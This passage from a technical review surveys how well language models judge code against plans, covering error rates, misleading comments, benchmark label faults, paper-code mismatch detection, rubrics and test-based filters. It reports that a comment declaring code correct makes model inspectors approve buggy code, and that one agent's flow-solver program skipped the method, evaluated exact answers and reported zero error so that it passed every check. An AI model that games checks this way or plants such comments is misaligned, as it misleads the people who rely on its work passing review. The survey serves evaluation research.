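*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, found that false acceptance was a larger problem than false rejection, the reverse of the results discussed so far. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

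Most of the 14 judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback. A majority vote of the judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four judges marked invalid raised that to 30.9%.

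The task was quite different from Jin and Chen's, as the judges already knew that the student's program was wrong and had to decide whether another model's comment on it was sound. They also saw the test results and a corrected program. Redundant remarks and optional improvements counted as valid, so a comment was invalid only if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that didn't exist.

The prompt probably also encouraged the judge to trust the feedback. It attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, had the judge compare the student's mistakes with the assistant's fix, and began its worked example with a comment marked valid. By contrast, Jin and Chen's longest prompt gave the model extra work only if it found a fault.

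Invalid feedback may also have been harder to spot than many benchmark bugs, because a capable model produced it while trying to be right, whereas those bugs are small changes to a correct program. Mahmud compared the two kinds of error on the same 42 circuit designs. Twelve models missed 28 of 504 bugs that a language model had written, but only 9 of 504 that came from changing a single operator or value. That difference is far too small to explain the Singapore result by itself, but it suggests that benchmarks with planted bugs make inspectors look safer than they are.

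No experiment has varied the task, the prompt and the material one at a time, so their shares of the gap are unknown. But even when judging code, the same model can lean towards false acceptances or false rejections. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o programs submitted to beginners' programming contests. GPT-4o rejected 15.3% of the correct Python programs and accepted 36.9% of the incorrect ones. On HumanEval with the verdict-only prompt, by contrast, its errors were mostly false rejections. GPT-5.3-Codex leaned towards acceptance when it judged its own formal specifications in *Verus-SpecGym*. It is therefore a mistake to call a model strict or lenient without saying what it was judging.

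### Names, comments and unused code

Moon and colleagues also tested whether an inspector's verdict changes with features that don't affect what the code does. They removed all comments from the contest programs and then added one misleading feature at a time. The table shows GPT-4o's error rates on the Python programs.

| Change to the code | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 36.9% |
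| A comment declaring the code correct | 7.8% | 49.0% |
| A comment suggesting that the author is a beginner | 20.4% | 29.0% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 39.5% | 17.5% |
| Variable names replaced with 24 random letters | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| One function that the program never uses | 22.3% | 32.8% |

Each change lowered one error rate and raised the other, much as changing the prompt does. The comment declaring the code correct raised approval most reliably across the models. It cut Llama 3.1 70B's false rejection rate on Python from 51.0% to 16.7% and raised its false acceptance rate from 16.5% to 41.9%. Larger models weren't consistently harder to mislead.

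Random names make code harder for people to read, yet in 80% of the comparisons they made the models more likely to approve it. Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect in Moon and colleagues' tests. But when they added eight to the Python programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate rose from 36.5% to about 53%, perhaps because longer code looks more thorough.

Telling the model to write test cases before judging reduced some of these shifts, but it also lowered Gemini's average accuracy on the unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

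Comments are a particular concern in a coding loop because the coder writes them. If the coder in the CylindFormer example had written "L2 distance, as in the paper" above the line that computes the squared distance, the inspector would read that mistaken claim alongside the code it has to check. Removing comments before inspection would prevent this, but it would also remove comments that explain a legitimate choice.

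Misleading names are harder to remove safely. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that models relied too heavily on names across four tasks, and that neither the prompts nor the fine-tuning tested fixed this. The effect was smaller and less consistent in a separate test where the nearby code was enough to determine the answer. The study doesn't recommend replacing names as a general safeguard, and Moon and colleagues' result with random names is a good reason for caution. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) adds that disruptive renaming led models to make more high-confidence errors, which a confidence threshold wouldn't reliably catch.

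Moon and colleagues tested models no newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was slightly more robust than the rest. Current models may be less suggestible.

### Faulty labels and old models

Jin and Chen's high false rejection rates are open to two objections: some of the "correct" programs may have been wrong, and the models are now old. Farrag's replication tests both, using the original programs and prompts. The six reviewers were GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, all of which were run in November 2026.

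The labels had serious problems. The MBPP test code defined its checks but never called them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 different requirements, so each correct program appeared about six times and one bad label could count against a model repeatedly. Seventeen of HumanEval's reference solutions and eight of MBPP's failed stronger tests. When Farrag compared the suspect reference solutions with their written requirements, 18 were defective, eight had ambiguous requirements, and three had tests with the wrong expected output.

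Some of the plans were faulty too. One MBPP task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its example gives 4 as the answer for 5. But the factorial of 4 is 24, which isn't divisible by 5. The example contradicts the requirement, so an inspector can't give a sensible verdict on code for that task.

Farrag then examined all 135 programs that passed the stronger tests but that at least one reviewer rejected under the longest prompt. Seventy-seven had real defects, 29 were ambiguous, and Farrag found no defect in 23. This examination was the first to reveal the defect in 39 of the defective programs, although a reviewer had already named it in 29 of those 39. Some of the "unsupported" complaints in Jin and Chen's count may therefore have been justified.

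The next table shows how false rejection changed at each step.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, disputed labels corrected | 3.7% | 5.9% |

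The largest drop in false rejections came from changing the models while keeping the labels the same. Farrag's setup also differed in its sampling settings and system prompts, so the newer models may not account for the whole drop. Correcting the labels then removed most of the remaining false rejections. The last two rows also include Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, so they aren't perfectly comparable to the first two.

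The 5.9% may be slightly too low. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected, and the programs they accepted probably contain others. The figure also depends on what counts as a deviation. Twenty-two of the 39 newly discovered defects appeared only at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for Java to store. If a plan doesn't cover such inputs, a developer might reasonably say the code conforms. Counting all programs with such defects as correct raises the rates to 5.0% and 8.7%.

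Both objections are therefore largely right about the size of the problem, but asking for an explanation and a fix still made inspectors stricter. On the labels checked with stronger tests, false rejection rose for all six models, by about the same proportion as in the original study. False acceptance fell only from 1.0% to 0.8% on the corrected labels because it was already so low.

Even these low rates produce a noticeable number of false alarms when most code is correct. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, the corrected rates imply that about 35% of rejections would be wrong under the longest prompt and about 25% under the verdict-only prompt. A pipeline that only needs a decision should use the verdict-only prompt. One that passes the explanation to a coder may reasonably accept the longest prompt's extra false alarms if something checks the proposed fix before the coder keeps it.

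Stronger models in the same families did better. On the labels checked with stronger tests, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs under the longest prompt, compared with 18.6% for Haiku 5.5. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, compared with 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash. Changing the prompt also affected both stronger models less.

### Recent models on other code

The Verilog results also show large differences between models from 2026. In Mahmud's standard test, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of correct modules and accepted 3.5% of buggy ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted no buggy modules but rejected 13.2% of correct ones. GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% of correct modules. Mahmud had confirmed the labels by simulation and removed six pairs whose failures came from the simulator, so bad labels are unlikely to explain much of the spread. However, most of the designs came from a public benchmark that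 may have been in the models' training data, so these error rates could be too low.

Accuracy is lower on harder problems. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports that accuracy in judging solutions to programming-olympiad problems started at 71.4% and rose to 87.4% with a system that verifies candidate programs and searches for counterexamples.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports much worse results for some of the strongest recent models, each of which reviewed about 1,090 cases. Claude Fable 5 accepted 92.9% of the wrong cases and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% of the wrong cases and rejected 58.4% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished wrong cases from correct ones better than the other nine reviewers, but it accepted 77.0% of the wrong cases and rejected 7.8% of the correct ones.

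These rates don't apply to ordinary short functions, where current models do far better. They do show that one low error rate isn't enough to judge an inspector. Subtracting the false rejection rate from recall gives 0 for an inspector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Fable 5 scores 0.05 and GPT-6 Astra 0.01, so replacing the lenient reviewer with the strict one would result in fewer missed errors but more false alarms, and the verdicts would be no more informative.

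## Judging a repository against a method description

An LLM inspector checking a research repository has to compare a whole paper with many files, rather than a brief requirement with one short function. In SCICOQA, the collection by Baumgärtner and Gurevych, the median paper has about 14,200 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and the median repository about 39,300. Of the 276 paper-code pairs, 73 exceed 100,000 tokens.

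Judging is difficult partly because of length and partly because a method description is much less detailed than the code that implements it. One paper in the collection describes a three-layer graph neural network, but after the first two layers the code also applies batch normalization, which rescales the values passed between layers. The paper doesn't mention this step or rule it out, so an inspector has to decide whether it is a routine detail or a change to the model. Baumgärtner and Gurevych count it as a mismatch.

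The evidence for one claim may also be spread across the code. Another paper defines a model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct. The code computes this share as an average but then stores the maximum instead, which is 1 if any answer was correct. An inspector that stopped at the average would pass the code. It has to follow both values through the program to see which one reaches the training data.

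A step that the coder left out has no location in the code. For example, one paper describes training image classifiers on a mixture of original and generated images, but its code trains them only on the generated images. No single line is wrong, so the inspector has to check that nothing else in the repository mixes the two sets before reporting the omission.

### How SCICOQA collected its cases

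These examples illustrate the three types of mismatch in the collection. The confidence score is a difference, because the code does something different from what the paper describes. The missing images are a code omission. The batch normalization is a paper omission, because the code contains an important component that the paper doesn't mention. When an inspector uses the paper as the plan, a paper omission counts as an addition by the coder.

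Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected their real cases from GitHub issues, where users report problems with published code, and from reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper. A small model, Qwen3 4B, narrowed 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories to 232 candidates, and the researchers kept 59. GPT-5 extracted another 132 candidates from 171 reproduction reports, and the researchers kept 65. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 then checked all 124 against the original papers and code, and the researchers settled any disagreements between the two models. This left 92 cases from 72 papers.

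This makes the labels fairly trustworthy, but it probably makes the test easier too. Someone had already noticed every mismatch, so the collection is likely to lack subtler ones. The last check also seems to have dropped cases that both models rejected, and the same two models were later tested.

GPT-5 planted 543 mismatches in the code of 204 other papers to provide more cases, including cases from outside computer science. Half of these papers come from fields such as physics, statistics and biology. The edits are small, averaging 2.4 lines added and 3.1 removed, and are nearly always in one file. For example, in a study of how small molecules bind to proteins, one paper's method keeps the parts of the protein within 20 ångströms of any atom of the molecule, but the edited code measures the distance from the molecule's centre.

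### What the models found and missed

Each of 22 models received a paper and its repository in one prompt and listed the mismatches it found. A separate model, GPT-OSS 20B, then judged whether anything on the list matched the known mismatch. Measured against human decisions on 1,039 such pairs, GPT-OSS 20B had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 87.5%.

The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real mismatches, a recall of 46.7%. GPT-5 found 38, or 41.3%. Missing more than half of the known mismatches is a poor result for an inspector. The six models that Farrag tested in late 2026 passed only about 1% of buggy short functions. The size of the code doesn't explain the whole gap, because Farrag's models were also newer and only had to give one verdict per function.

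The ranking of the top models means little. GPT-5 Mini listed 5.3 findings per paper and GPT-5 listed 4.6, and the recall score doesn't penalise extra findings. With only 92 cases, a five-case lead could also be due to chance.

Recall was higher on the planted mismatches than on the real ones, at 70.0% for GPT-5 and 56.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 had an advantage because it wrote the planted mismatches. Across the 22 models, recall on planted cases correlated strongly with recall on real ones (r = 0.94). The planted cases are therefore useful for ranking models, but they overstate how much a model would catch in practice.

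The next table gives recall by type, with real and planted cases combined.

| Model | Code omissions (67) | Differences (475) | Paper omissions (93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 68.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 70.1% | 63.8% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.7% | 56.4% | 41.9% |

Steps missing from the code were the easiest to catch because the paper names them, so the model knows what to search for. Details that the paper omits are harder to catch because the model has to start from the code and pick out the few choices that matter among the many that no paper would describe. This helps explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59.5% of the cases from GitHub but only 36.0% of those from reproducibility reports. Paper omissions make up half of the cases from reproducibility reports, compared with about a tenth of those from GitHub.

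Recall fell as the input got longer. When all the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 found 77.5% of the mismatches. When the last relevant file came after 131,000 tokens, it found 50.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall fell from 64.4% to 37.3%. Almost all the relevant files fitted within these models' limits, so truncation wasn't the main cause. But larger repositories may also contain harder mismatches. Planting the same mismatch at different positions would separate the two effects, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest this as a use for their method.

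The models were also tested with only the code, without the paper. For the eight best models, average recall on real cases fell from 39.9% to 20.8%. They could still find some of these cases because many repositories include a summary of the paper, and because a model may have memorized a published paper during training. On planted cases, average recall fell from 52.5% to 36.3%, though GPT-5 still found 51.0%. Some planted edits may therefore be detectable from the code alone, perhaps because nearby comments still describe the original version.

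False reports were less of a problem for the stronger models. In the audit of 20 papers, GPT-5 had a precision of 88.0%, while the weaker GPT-OSS 20B reached only 69.9%. More than half of GPT-OSS 20B's errors came from misreading code, such as not recognising that the paper and the code used different names for the same variable. GPT-5's few errors had mixed causes, including ambiguous passages in the paper and wrong assumptions about outside libraries. GPT-5's recall rose from 51.2% to 63.6% when a second scoring of the audit accepted a match with any of several descriptions of the same mismatch, so these recall figures depend quite heavily on how strictly findings are matched.

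### Checking from both directions

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) argues that a single agent tends to work in one direction, taking a claim from the paper and looking for it in the code. This can reveal differences and code omissions but not additions. The paper's system, also called Dude, splits the work among several agents and searches both from paper to code and from code to paper.

One agent breaks the paper's method into claims small enough to check separately, covering the algorithm, model, loss, evaluation, data and training. If the paper relies on another paper's setup, the agent looks up the details on the web. A code agent then searches the repository for each claim, labels it as matched, partly matched, mismatched or not found, and explains why.

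Vague claims often cause false reports. Suppose a paper says only that it normalises its features. Several implementations would satisfy that, but the code agent may assume one and report a mismatch because the repository uses another. Dude tries to prevent this with what Liu and colleagues call negotiation. A paper-side agent compares each explanation with the original passage. If the explanation assumes something the paper doesn't state, the agent rewrites the claim more precisely from the text, and a code-side agent checks the repository again. The default limit is two rounds, and allowing more didn't improve the results.

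Dude then works from the code back to the paper. An agent goes through the repository looking for choices likely to matter, such as extra loss terms, thresholds and special cases in the evaluation. It skips anything already on the list of claims. Another agent discards the choices that have little to do with the paper's contribution and checks whether the paper mentions the rest. Code that stores numbers with only eight bits, for example, matters a lot in a paper about compressing models but hardly at all in one about a new network design. If the paper doesn't mention one of the remaining choices, Dude reports a paper omission.

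Liu and colleagues tested the system on SCICOQA's 92 real cases. The table shows their results with GPT-5.4. The counts in its last two columns were calculated from their percentages.

| Setup | Recall | Precision | Known mismatches found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% | 54 | 5 |
| One agent told to check both ways | 64.1% | 84.3% | 59 | 11 |
| Two agents debating | 59.8% | 93.2% | 55 | 4 |
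| Naive team (no negotiation or filter) | 75.0% | 74.2% | 69 | 24 |
| Dude without negotiation | 75.0% | 87.3% | 69 | 10 |
| Dude without the filter | 81.5% | 74.3% | 75 | 26 |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 74 | 5 |

Splitting the work among agents found 15 more mismatches than one agent did, but also produced 19 more false reports. In a coding loop, the extra false reports would outweigh the gain if the coder acted on every report. Dude kept the gain and brought the false reports back down to five. Most of that reduction came from the filter, which removed 21 false reports and one real mismatch. Negotiation led to five more mismatches found and five fewer false reports. Debate barely improved recall, possibly because the debaters overlook the same things.

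Dude used about 7% more tokens than the single agent, while the naive team used 46% more. With the newer GPT-5.5, the single agent found 64.1% of the mismatches with a precision of 93.7%, while Dude found 82.6% with a precision of 96.2%. Upgrading the model therefore helped the single agent much less than reorganising the work did.

When Liu and colleagues calculate precision, they leave out any real mismatch a system reports that isn't among the 92 known ones. They count only invalid and trivial findings as false. If the findings were sorted correctly, Dude's full report is more precise than 93.7%, because the omitted findings are all real. But any false finding wrongly accepted as real would also be left out, instead of lowering the figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the findings with help from the researchers, and its judgements matched theirs in 47 of 50 sampled cases.

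A second test used 20 recent conference papers with no existing labels and counted every finding. Dude reported 45 valid mismatches and 3 invalid ones, a single agent reported 29 and 3, and the naive team reported 46 and 21. Dude's precision of 93.75% is close to the earlier figure. Recall is harder to judge, because the reference list contains only the 55 mismatches that at least one of the tested systems found.

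The single agent's 58.7% also isn't directly comparable with the 46.7% in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's study, because Liu and colleagues used a newer model, a different judge and agents that could search the code and the web. Web access is a particular worry because the GitHub issues and reproducibility reports behind the 92 cases are public, so the agents could have found them. Every setup in the table had the same access, so this is less of a problem for comparing the setups than for interpreting absolute recall.

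The inspector still missed 18 of the 92 mismatches between paper and code. In one case, the code used a sigmoid function to limit a module's outputs to between 0 and 1, while the paper described unbounded outputs. No sentence in the paper directly contradicts the use of a sigmoid, so spotting the mismatch takes some reasoning about what the function does to the numbers. One of the inspector's false reports came from a notebook that ran a single trial when the paper averaged several. The notebook was only a demonstration, but its name didn't indicate that.

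### Turning the plan into a checklist

Dude's list of claims is a kind of rubric, a set of requirements that a judge marks separately as pass or fail. The most elaborate rubrics for research code are in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), the benchmark on which DeepCode scored 73.5%.

Each of the 20 rubrics is a tree. The root is the statement that an agent has reproduced the paper's contributions. Branches split each requirement into smaller ones until an expert who knows the paper could check each item in under 15 minutes. One such item is whether the code rescales a reward to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 32 and rounds down. The trees have 8,316 of these items in total. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores.

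Of the items, 3,674 test whether the source code correctly implements something, 4,076 test whether a particular run took place, and 566 test whether the results match the paper's. Only the first type is a pure check of code against a plan, and for those items the judge sees the documentation and source code but no logs or results. The original papers' authors also clarified requirements that the text left too vague to settle, which resolves much of the ambiguity that Dude's agents have to negotiate over.

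The judge grades each item separately. If the repository is too long for the model, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads at most ten. This keeps the input short, but the judge can't find evidence in a file it didn't select.

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the judge's grades with their own. With o3-mini, the judge's accuracy and F1 score were both 0.83. The larger o1 reached 0.84 at more than twelve times the cost, while GPT-4o scored 0.73 and random guessing 0.49. Based on these results, Starace and colleagues consider the judge a reasonable stand-in for a human, but say it is less accurate than an expert.

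An accuracy of 0.83 means that about one verdict in six was wrong, but the averaged scores don't show whether the errors were mostly wrong passes or wrong failures. Two hypothetical pairs of error rates show how this affects a score like DeepCode's 73.5%. Both would give an accuracy of 0.83 on a set with equal numbers of met and unmet requirements. If the judge wrongly passes 17% of unmet requirements and wrongly fails 17% of met ones, correcting for those rates gives (0.735 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.34), or about 86%. If it wrongly passes 25% and wrongly fails 9%, the corrected score stays at 73.5%.

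There doesn't seem to be a published repeat of this test with a newer judge model. Later studies of similar judges give a mixed picture:

- *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers replications in the social and behavioural sciences, compared model and human grades on 128 checkpoints. The correlation was 0.659 for GPT-4o and 0.525 for GPT-5, so the newer model agreed less with people.
- *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared two judges that both ran GPT-5.5. One had a rubric for each task and the other had the same general prompt every time. Human rankings agreed better with the rubric judge, but there were still several tasks on which it disagreed with people.
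- *Into the Unknown* (2026) used rubrics to judge AI-written papers rather than code. The verdicts matched the experts' on all 41 judgements of whether a paper had followed the requested direction. On the major weaknesses that the experts raised and the rubrics covered, they matched in 80% of cases.

The last result suggests that a rubric works best for conditions stated in advance, which is encouraging for checking code against a plan. None of the three gives the share of real deviations in code that the judge missed.

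PaperBench's rubrics each took tens of hours to write, so a pipeline that produces a new plan every day can't use the same method. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an agent write the rubrics, for software issues rather than research papers. The agent read the issue and explored the repository as it stood before the fix, then wrote weighted criteria that any correct solution should satisfy. A second model judged proposed changes against the criteria without running any code.

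On 400 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, a change that passed the project's tests outscored one that failed them about 83% of the time. This result measures how well the scores rank changes, but it doesn't show what cutoff should separate passing from failing, which an inspector in a loop has to decide. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents, and judging a change cost about half a cent.

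Gerek and colleagues also separate two sources of error that a single accuracy figure combines. The rubric may omit a requirement or include one that the task doesn't impose, and the judge may give the wrong verdict on a sound rubric item. A better judge would fix only the second problem. Correct solutions still scored higher under Gerek and colleagues' own rubrics when they resembled the original developer's, despite instructions to the agent not to favour one approach.

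A rubric can also miss additions to the code. Its items come from the plan, so code with an unrequested loss term may still satisfy all of them. Gerek and colleagues partly address this with criteria about unrelated changes and altered tests, which is practical when the judge sees only a small change. For a whole repository, the inspector would need something like Dude's search from the code back to the paper.

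### From human papers to machine-written plans

SCICOQA's real cases come from papers and code written by people, whereas in a research pipeline a model often writes both the plan and the code. The benchmark's planted cases only partly resemble that setting, because a model made the edits but people wrote nearly everything around them.

A machine-written plan may be easier to check code against than a published paper. Researchers write papers for readers, often after the code is finished, and leave out details that seem routine. A pipeline writes the plan first, as instructions, and may be as detailed as DeepCode's blueprint. The inspector should then have fewer vague claims to misread. It can also be more suspicious of components the plan doesn't mention, because in a paper the researchers may simply have forgotten to describe them. The 46.7% could therefore understate what the same models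 would catch in a pipeline.

In other ways, SCICOQA may be easier than checking code against an agent's plan. Most of the best models did worst on its newest papers, which suggests that remembering older papers and their code had helped them. A model checking a plan that another agent has just written won't have that help.

The frequency of deviations could also differ. Every paper in SCICOQA has at least one known mismatch, and the 20 audited papers averaged more than six. Even the recent papers in Liu and colleagues' study, which had no existing labels, averaged nearly three. Fully conforming repositories may be so rare in published research that nobody can measure how often an inspector wrongly rejects one. If a pipeline's code has fewer deviations, the base-rate effect will make a larger share of the inspector's reports false.

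*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on machine-written plans. In the study, coding assistants planned and then wrote programs that evaluate other AI agents. Without special guidance, the assistants running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote plans that averaged 584 lines, and the code often did something much simpler. In a 1,031-line plan for evaluating a career-advice agent, an expert was to rate the answers from 1 to 5, but the code checked whether the answers contained certain keywords. With guidance that kept the plan to 134 lines and three measures, the code implemented exactly those three. Extra detail in a plan doesn't guarantee that the coder will follow it, and a short plan may work better.

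Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model could judge how well code followed such plans. Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of programs and decided which one followed its own plan more faithfully, or called a tie. It agreed with the majority of three human experts in only 24 of 40 cases, compared with 39 of 40 when judging which program measured more relevant things. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low agreement on plan-following to the subjectivity of the question. The result can't be converted into a miss rate, because the model was comparing programs rather than looking for deviations. Still, agreement was weak even though the model had access to both plans and all the code, which makes it harder to assume that explicit plans solve the problem.

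## What running the code adds to an inspector's judgement

Running code can settle whether an inspector's opinion of what it will do is correct. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, describe a change that GPT-5.4 made to the web framework Django. One kind of database lookup was supposed to reject any value other than true or false, so the model added a check that the value was in (True, False). But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the lookup still accepted 1. A reader could easily miss this error, but it made the project's official test fail.

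Running a program shows what it outputs for the chosen inputs, but not how it computes that output. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, had agents rebuild thirteen industrial software tools, including a fluid flow simulator, from written specifications. A real flow solver divides space into a grid and calculates the flow step by step. One agent's 134-line program had no grid. It took formulas for the exact answers from the specification, evaluated them, and always reported zero for an error measure that a solver has to calculate. When the researchers renamed one of its output fields and changed nothing else, it passed every check.

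A test can sometimes check the method too, if the plan specifies an intermediate value. In the CylindFormer example, a test could use two features 2 units apart. The L2 distance the paper calls for is 2, while the squared distance is 4. But someone has to think of that test, and the code has to let the test call the distance calculation separately.

### The Fix-guided Verification Filter

Jin and Chen found that their inspectors rejected a lot of correct code when they could only read it, and built a filter that uses the inspector's proposed fix as evidence. When the inspector rejects a function and supplies a corrected version, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. The final verdict is based on the results, not the inspector's explanation.

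| Original code | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the extra inputs | Accept the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original, because the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and let the inspector judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view; if that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

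The next table gives averages for the five models with the longest prompt. The false acceptance figures are averages of the models' published rates.

| Benchmark | False rejection, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

This is a good trade. If 20% of the code deviated from its plan, the HumanEval rates imply that the share of rejections that are justified would rise from about 31% to 59%. False acceptance rises because the filter can only turn rejections into acceptances, and it sometimes accepts a buggy program when the tests miss the bug. Jin and Chen say this is most visible on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate on HumanEval fell from 7.8% to 6.4%, which the filter can't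 cause. The before and after figures may come from separate runs, in which case some of the differences are due to chance.

The larger problem is that the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, and a new research project has no trusted test suite. A developer who has one can run it on the code directly and has much less need for an inspector's judgement.

Farrag reran the filter with six models from late 2026, using the benchmark's hidden tests in one version and only examples that a reviewer could find in the requirement in another. The two versions' decisions differed on just one of 1,555 verdicts on correct programs. Most of the reversals came from comparing the original and the fix on generated inputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Jin and Chen's result on MBPP must also have come largely from such comparisons, because the tests released for that benchmark never ran.

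The filter should therefore work without a hidden test suite, at least for short functions. It is harder to apply to research code, because method descriptions rarely include worked examples, and comparing two versions of a training program on dozens of inputs is impractical if each run takes hours.

The filter also helped Farrag's newer models less, cutting false rejection from 12.5% to 8.6%. It reversed 62 of 195 rejections of programs labelled correct. In 82 of the remaining 133, the original and the fix gave different outputs on some generated input. Farrag found that the requirement allowed the input in 64 of these cases, and that it supported the fix's output in 57 of them and the original's in two. Many of these programs were among the mislabelled ones described earlier, so the filter was right not to clear them.

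### Showing test results to the inspector

A simpler approach is to run tests and give the inspector the results. Guo and colleagues tried this with six models that reviewed changes GPT-5.4 had made to open-source projects. When given organised but unchecked notes about each change, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective changes but also rejected 62% of the acceptable ones. Given the official test results, it judged all 122 changes correctly, as did GPT-OSS-120B.

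The perfect scores are less impressive than they seem because the official tests also supplied the labels, so the models only had to read the answer and repeat it. Even so, Qwen-2.5 72B rejected 47% of the acceptable submissions. In a separate set of correct changes, the rejections that Guo and colleagues audited came from misreading. The explanations described the tests as having failed when the evidence showed they had passed. If a test result is decisive, a simple rule should use it to accept or reject the code, so that no model has to interpret it.

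Running the code helps much less when the results are less decisive. Farrag showed reviewers what each program returned on the requirement's own examples. The false rejection rate fell from 16.0% to 14.4%, and there was no clear effect on the corrected labels. The examples may not have covered the inputs that the reviewers' objections were about.

Without official tests, a model has to write new ones. In Guo and colleagues' system, a model writes a test for the requested behaviour, and the system keeps the test only if the original code fails it. This removes tests that would pass whatever the coder did. Changed code that failed a kept test was defective 82% of the time, but code that passed was acceptable only 30% of the time.

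About 30% of the submissions that changed any code were acceptable, and a passing test barely changed those odds. A failing test was somewhat more informative, but about 70% of these submissions were defective regardless of the test result. Both findings rest on roughly 20 submissions, because most never got a usable test. The system as a whole caught 76% of defective submissions and wrongly rejected 66% of acceptable ones. Nearly all of those false rejections came from the model that judged the cases the tests hadn't settled.

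### Writing tests from the specification

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) examined what a model needs to know to write useful tests. They wrote short requests for small Python functions, and fuller specifications that covered cases the requests left out. For example, the specification for a function that limits a number to a given range requires an error if the lower limit is above the upper one.

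Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 functions from the short requests, and 30 of them had bugs. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code. Every version of the experiment used the same number of tests except one, which used twice as many.

| What the test writer received | Buggy functions caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Short request | 0 |
| Short request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
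| Short request, with an instruction to list the expected behaviours first | 2 |
| Short request, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| Full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| Full specification as a list of rules, with one test for each | 30 |

The specification's content mattered more than the number of tests or how the model planned them. But comparing 27 with 2 exaggerates the benefit, because just telling the model to test edge cases raised the count to 18.

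The specification also gave the test writer information that the coder did not have. In a research pipeline, the coder and the inspector usually work from the same plan, so the gain would probably be smaller. Haeri and Ghelichi found no benefit on eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, because the models made no mistakes in 45 valid submissions.

Tests written from the specification also wrongly rejected correct code less often. On three other tasks, they did so in 0% of checks, compared with 33% for tests written from the short request with the edge-case instruction. The 33% seems to come from a single input, 0, to a function that converts a number to an Excel column name. In all three attempts, the test writer assumed that 0 should cause an error, but the specification covers only positive integers and the reference program returns an empty string. In a larger experiment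 that used Python's standard library as the reference, the rates were 0% and 68%, so the pattern doesn't depend on that one input.

The quality of the tests depends on the specification. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed its rules about invalid input, the number of bugs caught fell from 30 to 6. When they added a false rule that described the bug as correct behaviour, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of the 87 tests had the wrong expected result. A correct rule can also lead to a useless test. For a function that splits a list into chunks, one rule requires a chunk size of at least 1. The model tested a size of 0, which already caused an error, and missed the bug that appeared at −1.

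### An inspector that operates the page

Interactive charts show why an inspector may need to do more than run a program once. In *ICHART2Code*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a heat map that looked right but showed the wrong information when someone hovered over a cell. Their system has a coder, called the Developer, and an Inspector. The coder receives a screenshot of a chart, its data and a written description of how the chart should respond to the user, and writes a web page that reproduces the chart.

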